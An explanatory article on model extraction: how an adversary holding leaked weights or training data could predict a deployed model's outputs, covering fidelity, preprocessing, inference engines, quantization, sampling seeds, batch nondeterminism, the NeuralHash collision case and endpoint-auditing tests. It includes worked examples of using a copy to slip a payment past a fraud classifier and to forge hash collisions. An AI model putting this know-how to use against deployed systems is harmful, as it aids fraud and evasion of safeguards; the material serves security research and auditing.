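# Copying a deployed AI model from leaked weights or training data to predict its outputs

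## What does it take for a copy to predict a deployed model's outputs?

Most people who use a deployed machine-learning model don't have a copy of it. They send an input to a server and get an output back. The model is a file of numbers and a program that runs it, so anyone with the same file and program can run it where the owner can't observe them. As long as the owner leaves the deployed model unchanged, they can work out how it will respond to an input before anyone submits that input to the real service.

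Security researchers study how to make such copies in a branch of their field called model extraction or model stealing. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them, lists the competing terms used in the field. The deployed model under attack is called the target, or in some papers the "victim" or "oracle". A model that an adversary trains to imitate the target is called a surrogate, or alternatively a "substitute", "knockoff" or "student".

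### A model as a function

A model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a photograph or a question, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The architecture is the form of f, meaning which operations the model performs on x, in what order, and where it uses the weights.

In a neural network the architecture is a stack of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the computation of layer i as

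f_i(a) = g_i(A_i · a + B_i)

where a is what the layer receives, A_i is a table of weights, B_i is a list of added constants (the biases, which count among the weights in the wider sense) and g_i is a simple fixed step. A common choice for that step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

To train a network, a program repeatedly runs it on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs, which doesn't change its weights.

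Training and inference both involve chance. In training, the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. At inference, a language model usually picks its next word at random according to a list of probabilities. Computers produce these "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. For this reason, the entry *deterministic algorithm* in the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures allows that a program that uses random numbers may still be deterministic, meaning that its input completely determines its behaviour.

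### Why a static model is predictable, and what an update changes

The US Food and Drug Administration's discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked algorithm applies a fixed function, while an adaptive one keeps learning from the cases it meets. The AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared when the paper came out were typically locked. According to the agency's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, locked models can help ensure consistent performance.

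Consistency also makes the model predictable to an outsider, because the function they compute with their own copy today is the same one the deployed model will compute tomorrow.

Some commercial language models come with a similar guarantee. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases each new version under a new ID. However, some earlier Claude models also have a shorter alias that points to the newest dated snapshot, so the name in a customer's program does not always identify a fixed set of weights. Anthropic also warns that changes to the systems around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under the same ID, even though f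 stays the same.

After an update replaces θ with new weights, the adversary has a faithful copy of a model that is no longer in service. The average scores that developers publish with a new version are a poor guide to how well that copy predicts the new model's outputs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But the success rate on individual questions changed by more than measurement noise for 21% of the questions with Llama and 28% with Qwen, rising on some and falling on others.

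These are two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, far below the size of the leading systems. For the Qwen pair, the number of questions that got worse was no larger than Cacioli could produce by shuffling the version labels. But the study scored answers only as right or wrong, so a question counted as unchanged if the new version replaced one wrong answer with another, even though a prediction made from the old weights would have failed. Errors from using an old copy are therefore probably somewhat more common than these percentages suggest.

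Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", where the old version of a model was right and the new one is wrong. For example, when asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the benchmark's listed answer, the blue whale, and Qwen 3 gave the howler monkey. Both versions always took their most probable next word, so the difference came from the update rather than random sampling.

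An outdated copy keeps much of its value, since most questions in Cacioli's test showed no reliable change, but its holder can't easily tell which predictions no longer hold. The old model's confidence helps only partly. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence in the old version did not fully account for the flips, and that the connection was weaker on harder tasks.

### What the adversary may hold

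An adversary with the weights and the architecture is in the strongest position, because they have an exact copy of f and can run it directly. An adversary who has the training data instead can repeat the training to get a retrained copy. This copy will resemble f but will not normally match it everywhere, because training involves chance.

An attacker may be able to reach the weights or the data through a supplier that owns neither, such as a firm that stores the data, runs the servers or writes part of the software. The supplier may also be able to alter the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control of source code, such as the random number generator and third-party libraries, as one of an attacker's capabilities. NIST also mentions suppliers who add malicious code to a model.

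Far weaker is the position of an ordinary customer, who can only send queries and read the replies. How weak depends on what comes back. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access to a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes):

- only the label of the most likely class
- that label with a confidence score
- the labels and scores of the k most likely classes
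- the scores of all classes
- the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model turns into scores

The attacker's data and prior knowledge also matter. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 papers on copying image classifiers. In some, the attacker had data from the same distribution as the target's training data. In others, the attacker had only pictures of the same general subject, unrelated pictures, or no real pictures at all. The papers also differed in whether the attacker knew the target's architecture and whether the attacker started from a public model already trained on similar material. These differences make the results hard to compare, and a success rate means little without knowing what the attacker started with.

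NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows it fully, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that the developer chose for training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, for example when the attacker knows the model and its weights but not the training data. By that definition, a thief who has only the weights and architecture mounts a gray-box attack, whereas Jagielski and colleagues call the setting white-box whenever the adversary has the parameters. The difference hardly matters for prediction, because computing f(x; θ) requires the parameters θ but not the training data.

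### Four degrees of likeness

Whether a copy predicts a model's outputs depends on what "copy" means. Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible aims of copying from most to least demanding. In the table, f is the target and f̂ is the copy.

| Degree of likeness | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | f̂ has the same architecture and the same weights as f |
| Functionally equivalent | f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x |
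| High fidelity | f̂(x) = f(x) for most inputs x from a chosen distribution |
| Equal task accuracy | f̂ gives the correct answer as often as f does, or more often |

Fidelity is the quantity that matters most for prediction. For a classifier it is the probability that copy and target give the same label to an input x drawn from a distribution D:

fidelity = Pr[f̂(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from D

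An experimenter estimates fidelity as the fraction of N test inputs on which the copy's label matches the deployed model's label, f(x). Accuracy is calculated the same way, but with the correct answer, y, in place of f(x).

A copy's fidelity depends on D, the distribution of inputs used to measure it. A copy may agree with its target on nearly every ordinary photograph and still disagree with it on photographs altered to cause mistakes, so an adversary who plans to use altered photographs needs high fidelity on those. The choice of D doesn't matter for a functionally equivalent copy, which has 100% fidelity on any distribution.

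It may seem odd to separate functional equivalence from exactness at all, but different weights can compute the same function. Take a single ReLU neuron with one input x. It multiplies x by 2, adds 1, applies the ReLU and passes the result on with an outgoing weight of 0.5. For x = 3 the neuron computes 7 and passes on 3.5. Now multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10, and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The neuron computes 20 × 3 + 10 = 70 and passes on 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, as before. For x = −1 both versions have a negative number before the ReLU and pass on zero. In general, for any c > 0,

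(v/c) · max(0, c·w·x + c·b) = v · max(0, w·x + b)

where w is the incoming weight, b the bias and v the outgoing weight. The scale c must be positive, since a negative one would swap the inputs that the ReLU lets through with those it blocks.

Every ReLU neuron in a network allows this rescaling. Jagielski and colleagues add that reordering the neurons within a layer, or inserting a dead neuron that never contributes to the output, also changes the weights without changing the function. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which of these networks is the target, and can at best recover one that computes the same function. A thief who takes the weights file gets an exact copy. Either copy is enough to predict the target's outputs, apart from tiny rounding differences.

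Jagielski and colleagues show that proving a copy functionally equivalent to its target is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in the worst case. Their proof builds two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a subset-sum problem, a standard hard puzzle in which one must find numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Finding out whether the networks ever disagree is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. An adversary whose copy does not come straight from the target's weights will usually have to settle for measuring fidelity on a sample of inputs.

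### Why an accurate copy can be a poor predictor

Suppose a target answers nine of ten inputs correctly. Copy A repeats all ten of its answers, including the mistake, while Copy B answers all ten correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity to the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 90% | 100% |
| Copy A | 90% | 100% |
| Copy B | 100% | 90% |

B is the better model, but only A predicts all of the target's outputs. B's one wrong prediction is on the only input the target gets wrong, so an adversary can't use B to learn the target's mistakes in advance.

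Copies with equal accuracy can differ in fidelity. Suppose copy C is also right on nine of the ten inputs, but its mistake is on a different input from the target's. C then disagrees with the target on two inputs, so its fidelity is 80%, which is 20 points below A's even though their accuracy is the same. The same arithmetic helps in reading published figures. If a copy and its target are each right 90% of the time, they must agree on at least 80% of inputs, whether or not the copy has captured anything peculiar to the target. Only fidelity above that floor can give an adversary information about behavior specific to the target.

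The kind of copy an adversary wants depends on their motive. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service or to make money from the copy, and is happy with a copy that does the job better than the original, even if its outputs differ. An adversary on reconnaissance wants to learn how the model behaves in order to attack its security or the privacy of its training data, and needs a copy whose outputs match the model's.

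Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with points of two classes on a plane and a straight line, the target, that separates them imperfectly. A second line, at a slightly different angle, puts every point on the same side as the target does, including those the target gets wrong. It has perfect fidelity on the plotted points but would disagree with the target about a new point that fell between the two lines. A third line separates the classes without error, so it disagrees with the target on every point the target gets wrong. They expect the thief to choose the third line and the adversary doing reconnaissance to choose the second.

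Predicting a deployed model's outputs is a form of reconnaissance. Jagielski and Papernot point out that most extraction methods proposed by 2020 aimed at accuracy. A high success rate in these studies often measures how well the copy performs the target's task. A copy can score well on this measure and still miss the errors an adversary wanted to predict.

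## Given the weights, what else is needed to compute the same outputs?

Someone who steals a weights file has θ, but a deployed service does more than compute f(x; θ). Software prepares the input before the model receives it, and other software turns the model's numbers into the reply the customer reads. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that a company runs a language model as promised, and lists what determines the model's output: the architecture, weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. Both sides know the input in that setting, but an adversary often doesn't, because the operator may have changed or added to it before the model ran.

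### A fraud classifier with one step missing

Suppose a bank scores card payments on three features, with weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds everything up to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bank blocks any payment that scores 0.7 or more. A thief who has the weights and knows the threshold wants to predict what will happen to a payment with the features (1.5, 0.5, 1.0). The copy computes

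z = 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.8

which gives a score of 0.690, so the thief expects the payment to go through. But the bank's software rescales the third feature before the model receives it, and 1.0 becomes 1.2. In the real system z is 0.9, the score is 0.711 and the bank blocks the payment.

The missing step changes the decision only near the threshold. A score of 0.7 corresponds to z ≈ 0.847, and the rescaling adds 0.1 to z for payments with this third feature, so the copy gets the decision wrong only when it computes a score between about 0.679 and 0.7. If few ordinary payments fall in that range, the copy's fidelity on ordinary payments will be close to 100%. But a fraudster who uses the copy to adjust a payment until it just passes will end up in that range.

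### What the model receives

A copy needs the same preprocessing as the original model, including any rescaling of features. An image classifier usually needs pictures of a fixed size with pixel values in a fixed range, so a copy that resizes them differently runs the same weights on slightly different pictures. A language model needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a number. The weights work only with the numbering used in training, so a copy with another model's tokenizer will usually produce nonsense.

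Chat models also take input formatted with a template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Programs for running language models may apply different versions of this template. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) applied the template themselves when they compared several such programs in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, so that this difference would not affect the results.

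The copy also needs the system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before the customer's text. Without it, the adversary runs the right model on the wrong input. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. An adversary with Grok's weights and its usual prompt would probably have mispredicted many of its answers on those days.

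A changed prompt can make a model look like a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to catch companies that secretly swap the model they advertise for a cheaper one. One company that hosts the open model Qwen3.8-27B says in its documentation that it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged this host in 79% of simulated audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, but flagged ordinary hosts of the same model at most 3.5% of the time.

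Some services also search a collection of documents for each question and add what they find to the prompt. The model's input then depends on the collection's contents at that moment, so the service's answers can change while the weights stay the same. An adversary needs the documents and the search software as well as the model to predict the answers.

### Running the weights

The adversary also needs code that implements the model's architecture. Anyone can download such code for open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights). Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines (software that loads a language model and generates text with it), 121 of which run on the user's own machines.

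Pape and colleagues tested how much the choice of engine matters by running five open models through five engines and comparing the results with those from a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, number format and type of graphics processor the same. They also processed one request at a time and always took the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness.

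The largest gap came from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 1,319 maths problems, it scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with the Ollama engine. The two sets of answers differed on 27.37% of the problems, so a copy with exactly the right weights had a fidelity of less than 73%.

Most combinations did much better. Three of the other four engines scored within 0.25 percentage points of the reference on the same problems, and for the model Qwen3 4B, all the engines scored within 0.4 points of each other. But Pape and colleagues found that the share of answers that changed was often larger than the difference in accuracy.

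They trace the differences to two causes. Engines have different default settings, for example in how they process the model's scores, and an adversary who knows which engine the target uses can copy these settings. Engines also speed up the arithmetic in different ways, which changes how they round. The rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later token depends on that choice. Llama 3.1 8B under Ollama departed from the reference as early as the 12th token on a set of difficult science questions.

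The number format matters for a similar reason. Operators often quantize a model, rounding its weights from, for instance, 16 bits each to 8 or 4, to save memory and money. Rounding the fraud classifier's weights and bias to the nearest quarter gives 0.75, −1.25, 0.5 and −0.25. For the payment above, with the third feature correctly rescaled to 1.2, the score drops from 0.711 to 0.701, and the bank still blocks it. If the third feature were 1.19, the original model would give 0.710 and block the payment, while the rounded one would give just under 0.700 and let it through.

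How much quantization changes a language model depends on how many bits it keeps per weight. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish three open models from their quantized versions by their answers alone. They had partial success with 4-bit versions, but none of their three methods could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Karvonen and colleagues compared outputs generated with the same seed and could identify 4-bit versions almost without error from 300 tokens. An adversary with 16-bit weights would therefore probably find a 4-bit service harder to predict than an 8-bit one.

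### From scores to an answer

The decoding settings determine how a service picks each token from the language model's list of probabilities. The temperature controls how often it takes less likely tokens, cutoffs exclude the least likely ones, and penalties lower the chances of tokens that have already appeared. A copy that lacks the penalties will repeat words that the real service avoids.

Operators don't always document these settings. Mei and colleagues report from their earlier work that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies a penalty of about 1.5 to repeated tokens on its own service. When they left penalties out of the settings their test treats as honest, the test wrongly flagged the developer's service in 26.9% of audits with short answers.

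A copy also has to reproduce the operator's mistakes. In 2025 a bug in Anthropic's service kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Karvonen and colleagues recount that Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. Someone running Claude's weights correctly would not have predicted those characters. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that year affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and the company took weeks to notice them.

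Finally, the adversary needs any thresholds and output filters. The fraud classifier's threshold of 0.7 is not in its weights, and an adversary who guessed 0.72 would wrongly expect the payment with a score of 0.711 to go through. Chatbots may have filters that replace an answer with a refusal, and a copy without the filter would predict the answer instead of the refusal. Such a filter is often a model itself, so the adversary needs its weights too.

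### The NeuralHash case

In August 2021 outsiders rebuilt NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple had shipped on its phones, and ran it on other machines. Apple had announced early that month that it would check customers' photos for known child sexual abuse material. 9to5Mac explained that most large technology companies scan photos in the cloud, while Apple planned to do part of the work on the phone. NeuralHash would turn each photo into a hash, a 96-bit fingerprint, and the system would compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. The hash was supposed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the photo.

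This required the model to be on the phone, and it already was. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that a developer, Asuhariet Ygvar, had found the code hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python. Ygvar, apparently a pseudonym according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, also published a tool that converts the network to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. All this happened within about two weeks of Apple's announcement. Apple had at least hidden its model, whereas *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of three app stores in which 34% to 76% of the models inside phone apps had no protection.

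The rebuilt model did not always give the same hash as an iPhone. A note quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Convert Apple NeuralHash model for CSAM Detection to ONNX* (2021) warned that the hash might be a few bits off, and that Apple's own devices differ from one another in the same way. This is again because different chips round slightly differently, and in a network with more than 200 layers these differences can grow enough to flip a bit of the hash.

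How much a few wrong bits matter depends on what the adversary wants to predict. A copy that gets 3 of a photo's 96 hash bits wrong still has 97% of them right, but it has predicted the wrong hash if the system requires all 96 bits to agree for a match.

The copy was good enough to find weaknesses. Within hours of its publication, Cory Cornelius used it to produce a collision, in which a real picture, apparently of a dog, and an artificial image had the same hash. The blog post *some links related to apples neuralhash algorithm as it was reverse engineered* (2021) also lists a catalogue of naturally occurring collisions between ordinary pictures in the public collection ImageNet. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported that, in early tests, cropping or rotating an image changed its hash. It said the next step was to make harmless pictures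 that NeuralHash would classify as prohibited.

According to the round-up *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Apple told the news site Motherboard that the version Ygvar had rebuilt was not the final one it would use for the scanning. If so, outsiders had an accurate copy of a model that Apple had shipped, but could not be sure that the copy would predict the planned system's hashes.

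NeuralHash was also only one part of that system, which included human reviewers. Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition tools, ran the colliding images through CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words, and CLIP told them apart. A later check by an independent model could therefore still catch an artificial picture that fooled NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork argued that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. That seems right for the security of the whole system, but the case also shows that someone with a model's weights can predict its outputs closely without knowing what the full system will do with them.

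### Do two endpoints run the same model?

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, run them locally and compare the answers with those from a company's endpoint (the address customers send requests to). Someone making this comparison is in the same position as an adversary who has the weights but doesn't know the rest of the system.

The differences between hosts can be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's evaluation of companies that host its open model, Kimi K2. Some hosts were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on a coarse measure of how the model called outside tools.

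Because most services choose words partly at random, researchers can't simply compare two answers word for word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of answers instead. For two answers y and y′, they count the positions k(y, y′) at which both have the same token, so "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. If P is the local model and Q the endpoint, the distance between them is

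average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

where every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. If both run the same model in the same way, an answer from P resembles one from Q as much as it resembles another from P, and the distance is close to zero. To decide how large a distance counts as a difference, the researchers simulate many comparisons of the model with itself. They then set the limit so that only a chosen share of these, usually 5%, exceeds it. This share is the false-alarm rate. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

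In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together, and the paper states that the company did not learn of the work before publication. Together disclosed that it quantized models, so an endpoint can pass this test without running the weights exactly as Meta released them.

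Zhu and colleagues developed a test that sends each question to the endpoint only once and to a local copy 100 times. It then ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones by how unlikely its words are under the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many questions are spread evenly, so the test measures how uneven they are. It found a difference in 96% of trials for Llama 3.2 3B at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the model on another type of graphics processor.

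Zhu and colleagues also found that a version of Gao and colleagues' test that compares characters gave a misleading result for Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint. The test flagged the endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

Companies may also send only some requests to a cheaper model, so most answers still come from the right one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a substitute. Mei and colleagues designed their test for this case. They score how improbable each answer is under the local model, and choose the temperature at which the batch looks typical, which accounts for most of the differences between honest hosts. Then they count the answers that still stand out and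 flag the endpoint if there are more than honest settings produce.

The table compares the three tests on known substitutions, except for the false-alarm rate in the last row, which comes from real endpoints.

| Test | Answers for one audit | False-alarm rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 250 from each side | 5% | median of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked versions |
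| Zhu and colleagues | 100 from the endpoint, 10,000 from the local copy | 5% | 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions, 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, averaged over all shares of substituted answers |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 from the endpoint | at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of answers substituted |

The rows cover different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the tests. Mei and colleagues did compare the tests directly on short answers with 10% substituted, and both older tests had a power of zero. They work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and used their own adaptations of the older tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

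Passing such a test is weak evidence that a copy will predict individual answers. Mei and colleagues' test almost never detected the substitution when a tenth of the longer answers came from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's platform. When a quarter of them did, the test raised an alarm in only 7% of audits. Yet Cacioli compared model versions and found that successive releases can differ on many individual questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, also warns that passing it does not certify that a reseller serves the real model.

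An adversary can use similar methods to identify a target model or detect an update to it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to recognize a model from the distribution of its one-token answers. For example, when asked for a random number, models give some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model.

To detect model updates, Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, most inputs give the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. On a border input, the same change can make one of the tied tokens appear every time. They find border inputs by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. Later checks cost about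 a thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only the output text.

An adversary who runs the same weights on another engine or chip also introduces small changes, which are most likely to alter the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable.

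## How closely can a copy of a language model predict its exact words?

An adversary with the right weights, prompt, settings and software can still fail to predict a language model's answer word for word, because most services choose tokens partly at random. Computers also round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can change with the number of customers using the service at that moment. Either random choice or rounding can change a single token, which can change the rest of the answer.

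### Sampling without the seed

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The serving program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100%, which gives greedy decoding.

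An adversary with an exact copy can compute all these probabilities. They know how often the service would give each answer if someone asked the same question thousands of times, but not which answer it will give next. Their best guess at each step is the most likely token. If that token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the chance that the service produces exactly the predicted answer is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, the adversary guesses nine tokens correctly before the first miss.

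Sampling a prediction from the copy at the service's temperature works even worse, because the copy and the service would have to draw the same token each time. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two independent draws match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Errors compound this way whatever their cause. The table gives the chance that a whole answer matches, assuming each token has the same chance of matching if all earlier tokens matched.

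| Chance that each token matches | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically zero |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In real answers, some tokens are more predictable than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Reproducibility* that at many steps a single token has a probability close to one, for example when it completes a word that the previous token began. Most of the uncertainty is at the remaining steps, so an answer with few of them, such as a date or a standard legal phrase, is much easier to predict than the same number of tokens from a short story.

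A lower temperature also makes the output much easier to predict. If the only candidates at each step are two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.988. The chance of predicting all 100 tokens then rises from 1 in 38,000 to about 29%.

### What the seed adds

Someone who knows the generator's seed can predict the service's random numbers. Strictly speaking, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model's output depends on the generator's state, which is its current position in the sequence of numbers and changes with every draw. If one generator served many customers in turn, the adversary would need to know both the seed and how many numbers it had already produced. Some inference engines remove the need to know this count by giving each request its own generator. According to Karvonen and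 colleagues, the popular engine vLLM lets a customer set the seed for each request.

The adversary also needs to know how the service uses the random numbers to choose tokens, and there are two common methods. In the inverse probability transform, the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number, u, and chooses the token whose segment contains u. Suppose the candidates for the next token are "Queens" with probability 0.5, "Manhattan" with 0.3 and "Brooklyn" with 0.2. "Queens" covers 0 to 0.5 and "Manhattan" covers 0.5 to 0.8, so if u is 0.62, the program chooses "Manhattan".

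In the Gumbel-Max trick, the program draws a separate random number g_i for every token, from a particular bell-like distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

z_i + T · g_i

Both methods choose each token with the correct probability, but they will usually produce different answers from the same seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ollama and Hugging Face's library use the first method and vLLM uses the second. Knowing the seed is therefore little help to an adversary running an engine that uses the other method.

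Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, causes a similar problem. A small "draft" model proposes several tokens at once, and the large model accepts or rejects them. The probabilities of the final answers stay the same, but the program uses its random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check such answers afterwards that requires a copy of the draft model and a record of which tokens the large model accepted. An adversary predicting the answer in advance would also need the draft model and would have to reproduce the accept-or-reject steps.

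Few adversaries will know the seed of somebody else's request. A customer who sets their own seed knows it, but they can read the answer and don't need to predict it. A supplier who controls the random number generator's code is more worrying, because they could know or choose the seed of every request. NIST's taxonomy lists control of this code among an attacker's possible capabilities.

### How rounding can change a word

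Two runs of the same model on the same input often give different answers, even at temperature zero, where the model doesn't choose words at random. This happens because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of addition.

Take a machine that keeps three significant digits, and let it add 0.04 seven times to 10.0. The first addition gives 10.04, which the machine rounds to 10.0. The same happens with the other six, so the total is still 10.0. Now let the machine split the eight numbers into two groups of four and add each group separately. The group with the 10.0 in it still gives 10.0, but the other gives 0.16, and together they make 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. (The exact total is 10.28.)

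If this total is the score of the token "Queens" and the token "New" scores 10.1, the model continues with "New" under the first order of addition and with "Queens" under the second.

Language models usually run in low-precision number formats, where the order of additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant digits. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added. In the 32-bit format FP32, which holds about seven digits, both orders give the same total.

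Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains why a service would change the order from one request to the next:

1. A server processes the requests that are waiting at the same time together, as a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) works more efficiently that way. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
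2. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch there is enough work to give each core whole sums to calculate. With a small one some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds up their partial results.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and with it the rounding of the tokens' scores.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change in rounding can put the other one first. The model then continues from that token.

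The programs lack batch invariance, which means that the number of customers' messages processed together affects the last digits of the arithmetic. The content of other customers' messages doesn't affect the answer.

When a GPU generates text with a language model, the order of addition almost never depends on which core finishes first, though GPUs can behave that way. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the popular but mistaken explanation that outputs vary because of this timing. When the company multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests again will give exactly the same answers.

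Because the rounding depends on the server's load, an adversary inside the company who could see how the server grouped its requests could in principle reproduce every answer. Nobody could do this if the rounding depended on which core finished first. An adversary outside the company can't see the grouping, so the rounding looks random to them.

The load may affect the answer in another way in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Karvonen and colleagues explain that each sub-network may have a limited capacity, so which ones a token passes through can depend on the other requests in the batch.

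### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights. At temperature zero, with each answer 1,000 tokens long, the model produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times.

Someone who always predicted the most common answer would therefore have been right 7.8% of the time. Running a copy of the model once, under similarly varying load, would have matched a given answer even less often on average, because the copy might have produced any of the 80.

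But all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, which 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A prediction of the first paragraph would almost always have been right.

The company then replaced the usual programs with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

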